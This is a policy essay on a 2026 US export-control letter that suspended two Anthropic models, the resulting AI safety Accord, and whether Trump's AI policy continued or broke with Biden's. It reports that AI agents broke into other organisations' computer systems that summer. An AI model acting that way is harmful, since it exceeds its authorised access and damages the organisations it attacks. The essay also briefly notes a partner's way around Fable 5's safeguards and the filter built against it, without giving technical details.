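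Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

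This was an is-informed letter, the same tool that had stopped Nvidia's sales of the A100 in 2022. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, according to the legal-affairs site Just Security. Under the export rules, a "foreign person" is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, as well as any organisation not formed under American law. The letter's effect on a user therefore depended on nationality and place:

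- An American citizen in Ohio could lawfully keep using Fable 5.
- A Canadian colleague in the same office, on a work visa, could not use it unless Anthropic obtained a licence.
- Anthropic's own foreign researchers could not use the models they had helped to build.
- On a plain reading of "any destination worldwide", even an American visiting Toronto needed to be covered by a licence.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening and left its other models running. The American in Ohio lost access that the letter had not prohibited. The export control worked as a domestic recall only because Anthropic did not already verify its users' citizenship. A company that did could have kept serving Americans at home.

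### Why did the government act?

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, and his department at first declined to comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays an account from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that officials then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. The partner was Amazon, whose researchers had written a report on the weakness.

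Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It said the results were minor and that other public models could produce them too. It argued that perfect safeguards do not currently seem possible, so applying this standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to create a fair and transparent process for doing so.

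Outsiders can't fully check either account. The government has published no evidence, and Anthropic ran its own comparison with other models while it was trying to get its products back. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. But Anthropic later reported that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, had tested both the replacement safeguards and the original ones that led the Commerce Secretary to act, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

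Some people suspected a political motive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. But Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks, which makes a campaign to cripple the company less likely. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that agencies outside Commerce had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). By contrast, an ordinary application to sell one H100 to China goes to three other departments for review.

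### Was access an export?

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. One export-control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

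The letter was lawful only if export law controls AI models, if giving a person access to a model counts as exporting it, and if the risk justified a worldwide restriction. Lawyers have raised doubts about all three.

Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing in Mondaq (2026), note that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered only weights. Rozenshtein agrees that weights are the clearest fit for export law, but people who use a model online never receive them. He suggests that some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology instead, such as those containing information necessary to build hacking tools. The main difficulty is that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole without identifying any such answers, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

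The government's case on access looks even weaker. BIS's past advice supported the opposite position, as it did on rented chips, and the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use.

The government could answer that access to a model can let someone copy much of its ability. In a technique called distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But BIS is already lenient about a similar problem. Under its rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program, the version a computer runs, is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct part of the source code from it.

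The rule on military intelligence covers particular countries, while Lutnick's letter restricted foreigners regardless of their country or occupation. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern, but they find no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

Rozenshtein considered the letter's legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter and had to guess which provisions Lutnick had used. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The controls ended a week later, which gave the court less reason to decide, and no ruling seems to have settled the matter.

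### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a new letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because officials could choose who used it.

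On the same day another developer, almost certainly OpenAI, announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. It gave officials the partners' names and described the arrangement as temporary. No public order required this, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products has good reason to agree. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) asked how voluntary the June order's review process could be after what had happened to Anthropic.

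Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. He told Anthropic he was lifting them because it had agreed to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to the German broadcaster DW. Publicly, he said that two weeks of joint work had ensured Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that a new filter blocked more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found. The filter also rejected more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious weaknesses, and supply computing power for government tests.

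The government has an unusually strong way to make Anthropic keep these promises. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the letter lifting the controls set no criteria for bringing them back and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Breaking a promise might not be an offence, but Lutnick could reimpose the controls with another letter the same day. Anthropic also could not count on early testing to protect it, since it had already worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

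### The White House Accord

The next set of promises covered more companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page Accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Concern about AI safety had grown over the summer, partly because AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the four layers of protection that the companies agreed to adopt:

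- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, look for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats, and prevent models from getting into systems without permission;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor that assesses the same controls; and
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees this work and receives the reports.

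Trump called the standards "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they "have to self-police", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Accord sets no legal penalty for companies that ignore it and suggests only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

Biden had also obtained voluntary promises from leading developers in 2023. The Accord goes further by requiring an outside auditor and involving company boards, but the auditor checks whether a company's controls work as designed, so a company with weak controls could still pass. The auditor and the internal team report to the board committee, and none of the Accord's four layers requires the company to send the results to the government.

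The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, because competitors would be agreeing on how they develop their products. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, using the term he had just told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report would be due around 1 February 2027.

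At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked the President's science and technology advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models. Conservative news site RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that Clayton also announced a "protocol and path" for carrying out the Accord. Kupor said the government was "not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance. For enforcement, he pointed to existing product liability and corporate responsibility laws, most of which apply only after something has gone wrong. The Force has no publicly known power to stop a model's release.

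Officials from the Force met the Accord's signatories on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines make the promises easier to check, but the White House announced no penalty for missing them, and the wording on the board committee is especially loose.

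Developers' legally binding duties come mainly from state laws, which require them to publish transparency plans and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires safety audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes two bills in Congress. The pending AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down the most powerful systems, and the FRONTIER Act would set federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

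## Did the second Trump administration continue the pattern or break with it?

The second Trump administration kept parts of Biden's approach and changed others. In early December 2026, an exporter still needed a licence to send an H100 to Shenzhen, and a developer in Texas could still train a model of any size without federal permission. But the developer no longer had to report the training run, officials had traded access to chips for money and minerals, and the Commerce Department had used export law against two American models.

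Some writers see continuity, because both administrations controlled chips by law and left most domestic AI development to voluntary arrangements. Others see a break, because Washington changed its demands at home and its aims for the chip controls. Since the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, several have argued instead that the distinction between foreign and domestic rules has become less clear. The six tests do not all support the same reading.

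| Test | Sending AI chips to China | Building AI models at home | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule | Licence still required, with easier review for H200-class chips | Still allowed; no federal duty to report | Continuity |
| Power to stop the activity | BIS can still refuse a sale | None over training, but Commerce restricted access to two models for 18 days | Blurring |
| Size at which the rule applies | Still one chip, if it is powerful enough | A secret threshold for a voluntary programme | Break |
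| Maximum penalties | Still up to 20 years in prison | None for not reporting; export penalties for defying a letter | Break for most companies, blurring for Anthropic |
| Legal durability | Rules in force, though officials often change how they apply them | An executive order and promises | Continuity |
| Enforcement | New blacklistings, but evidence of continued smuggling | One letter | Unclear |

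### Regulating AI through its components

In 2025 Sacha Alanoca and Maroussia Lévesque argued in the Guardian that the United States does regulate AI, mainly through components such as chips, despite its talk of free markets. They wrote that both administrations "have a track record of heavily shaping AI systems in their own way", as quoted in a notice of the article by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Don't be fooled. The US is regulating AI* (2025).

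Trump continued the chip export controls that Biden's officials had run since October 2023, but dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which they announced in their last week. His officials kept Biden's thresholds, and in April 2025 they required a licence for the H20, a chip Biden had let through. The November 2026 rule was narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule, although a law firm's article, Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), named it after that rule. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and the new rule added five, whereas Biden's would have covered the whole world. Morrison Foerster describes the new rule as restoring the earlier licence requirements for particular groups of countries.

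Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues more broadly in *The Unexpected Robustness of American AI Regulation* that commentators overlook American AI regulation because they concentrate on Congress, while much of it happens elsewhere. Both presidents fit this account, since neither got a general AI law from Congress. Biden based his reporting duty on a law from 1950, and Trump's officials restricted Anthropic's models under one from 2018.

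Some critics of the pattern think it continued. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that American strategy still rests on the mistaken assumptions that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead and that regulating AI at home would hand the lead to China. Against the first, they point out that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Against the second, they note that Chinese developers had filed more than 700 models with regulators by the end of 2025, each of which had to pass a security assessment before its public release.

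The traffic figures are weak evidence about the chip controls. Cheap models can become popular without being the best, and nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done with unlimited H100s. The filings are better evidence because they show that a country can review models before release and still have a fast-moving industry. Biden's officials also worried about slowing American developers, so this criticism applies to both administrations.

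Supporters of the continuity reading have to play down the end of the reporting duty, which is awkward under the definition of AI regulation in *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a classification of AI laws in five jurisdictions. The paper counts only binding rules, and it uses Executive Order 14110 as its American example because the order required companies to report their largest training runs. It also says, incorrectly, that the order required safety tests. By the paper's standard, Trump revoked the main federal AI regulation and replaced it with promises. Alanoca and Lévesque can avoid this conclusion only by counting chip controls as AI regulation too.

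Chip export controls can reasonably be counted as AI regulation, because chips determine who can train large models. Biden's domestic reporting requirement was light and applied to few companies. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* notes that the United States has traditionally dealt with harm after it happens, through lawsuits and consumer protection, and that Biden's order was a step towards prevention. By revoking the order, Trump therefore broke with Biden but returned to the older American approach.

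### What did Washington want from the chip controls?

The second Trump administration announced a break in May 2025, when the Commerce Department said it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said the administration rejected Biden's attempt to impose "ill-conceived and counterproductive" AI policies on Americans. The administration also claimed that the rule had "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review notes, although officials had never enforced it.

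In his statement, Kessler discarded an export rule; Trump had ended the domestic reporting duty four months earlier. Kessler also promised to keep American technology away from adversaries, which had been Biden's aim too. His statement is good evidence that the new officials disliked Biden's methods, but much weaker evidence that they wanted a different outcome in China.

Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), published five days before that announcement, offers a more precise way to look for a change. It divides the aims of international AI policy into three:

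- **Control** keeps the most powerful AI systems, and the chips to build them, in the United States and a few close allies.
- **Promotion** gets as much of the world as possible to buy American chips and services.
- **Leverage** uses access to chips to win concessions from other governments.

Carnegie saw Biden's rule as a compromise among all three. Biden's officials had tried bargaining with chips before the rule, so the practice did not begin with Trump. They spent months helping to broker a deal between Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, but failed to reach a wider agreement with the Emirati government.

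Opponents of the rule could still share its aims. Even Carnegie wanted to change much of it. Carnegie proposed moving Israel, Poland, Switzerland and others into the favoured group, which would have helped American sales. It also proposed cutting the annual exemption for small orders from about 1,700 H100s per company to about 300, with the limit doubling each year for three years, which would have made smuggling harder.

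In 2025 leverage grew more in importance than any other purpose of the chip controls, and Trump used it to bargain with China. Biden's officials had offered more chips to countries such as India in return for security assurances. Trump's officials linked H20 sales to a deal with China over rare-earth magnets, then suspended the subsidiaries rule as part of a trade truce. Carnegie's article discussed bargaining with India and the Gulf states, and predicted that the existing controls on China would stay in place. The restrictions on the main rival instead became negotiable, which is the strongest evidence in the export record that Trump broke with the earlier pattern.

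The government's share of the revenue fits none of the three aims. The H20 payment and the H200 tariff take money from American companies' sales and bring no concession from Beijing. They also give the government a financial reason to approve exports that its licensing officers are supposed to judge on security grounds.

The administration gave control more weight again in November 2026, with a rule that covers Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil at once. Carnegie had expected new controls on Malaysia and Thailand, and had warned that smugglers would then move on, perhaps to India or Latin America, and force yet more rounds of controls. But officials did not give up their other aims. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to promote "the global adoption of American technology" while protecting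 national security. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also requires a licence for the United Arab Emirates except in transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. Officials can use that list in bargaining.

The case that Trump broke with the pattern is simpler in domestic policy. Three days after revoking Biden's order, he signed another on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Vice-President JD Vance said in his first major speech abroad that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Peak's *The U.S. wants to regulate AI after all*. The administration also tried to stop the states from regulating AI themselves, and an early version of its 2025 budget bill would have overridden their AI laws.

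That attempt has not worked so far. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that laws in three states overlap enough to form a single system, comparable in some ways to the European Union's AI Act. A developer may therefore have more binding duties now than in 2024, though the main ones are no longer federal.

The end of reporting, the revenue payments and the bargaining with Beijing fit the view that the second Trump administration broke with the pattern. The November 2026 rule fits less well, because it restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips more tightly than Biden had. The rule may have been a reaction to scandal and pressure from Congress, as supporters of this view could argue, but it is now law.

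### Is one letter enough to blur the line?

*The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, sees the Anthropic letter as a reversal of Trump's own policy. Ten days earlier, Trump's order on frontier models had ruled out using its voluntary framework as a basis for licensing. The paper calls the letter "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed", with even less process. "Recall" would be more accurate than "preclearance", since Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. But the complaint about process is fair, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic only 90 minutes.

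Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who wrote that the government had in effect created a new statutory authority for regulating AI, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. Only Congress can create statutory authority, however, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick claimed that an existing statute already provided it. Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, called the result a "standardless export letter". Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his wider argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

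A more ordinary explanation is that officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking tools, which would have given them reason to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls this "the system working as designed" and finds the government's case persuasive. On this view, the letter continues the earlier pattern, because Biden's officials had used the same kind of letter against Nvidia in 2022.

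The letters were similar, but their effects differed. Nvidia's American customers could keep buying A100s after August 2022, while Anthropic's American customers lost Fable 5. Export rules for foreigners also apply to many employees of American AI companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad. They conclude that the letter locked out most of those laboratories' engineers, which is too strong, since many people born abroad are citizens or permanent residents, whom the letter didn't cover. Still, a company that lost even a quarter of its engineers would struggle to develop its own model.

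Whether one letter matters depends partly on what followed it. In 2022 BIS replaced its private letters with a published rule within six weeks. In 2026 Lutnick withdrew the letter after 18 days, and no general rule on access to models had followed by early December. The November rule abolished the 4E091 category, which had been the clearest legal basis for controlling model weights. When AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, the White House responded with the voluntary Accord.

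A more lasting version of the control would also need a firmer legal basis than the one for Lutnick's action, which Harvard Law Review calls "novel and uncertain". The journal considers whether the Treasury could have used its sanctions powers instead, since its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred using those powers against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

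OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. It limited its GPT-5.6 model at the White House's request but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (Outlook Business, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

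Anthropic's commitments also outlasted the letter, because they covered "future models" as well as the two that Lutnick had restricted. The government thus regained from one company some of the information that Biden had required from all the largest developers.

There could also be letters that the public doesn't know about. Anthropic had to explain why two products were no longer available, but a company that received a letter about an unreleased model might not disclose it.

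One letter disproves the claim that Washington is always lenient at home. It also changes how developers must plan, because R Street is right that any later administration can try the same thing. The United States would have a licensing system for models only if officials used the power against several companies or wrote it into a rule, and a court would probably have to uphold it. The blurring reading therefore describes a power officials have shown they are willing to use, while the other two describe what happens to most companies most of the time.

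### Law, purpose and effect

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. On legal authority, continuity is the best-supported answer. BIS still runs the chip controls under ECRA, and no statute requires a licence to train a model. A new order could restore even the reporting duty. Lutnick's letter shows that ECRA may reach further into domestic business than Biden's officials tried to apply it, but no court has confirmed that.

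The stated goals of domestic AI policy changed more than those of chip export policy. Biden's officials wanted to learn what the largest models could do before deciding on stronger rules. Trump's officials began by treating such rules as obstacles, then became more worried as models got better at hacking. Both administrations said they wanted to preserve an American lead over China and deny it military advantages. They disagreed about whether selling China older chips would help or hurt those goals, and Trump's officials also disagreed among themselves.

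The practical effects are the hardest to classify as continuity or a break. Trump's approvals of chip sales to Chinese buyers look like a sharp break, but few or none of the H200s had arrived by the summer of 2026. Chinese companies had lawfully imported large numbers of H20s under Biden's supposedly stricter rules. Biden's domestic reporting requirement is not known to have delayed any model. Under Trump, who abolished the requirement, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for more than two weeks.
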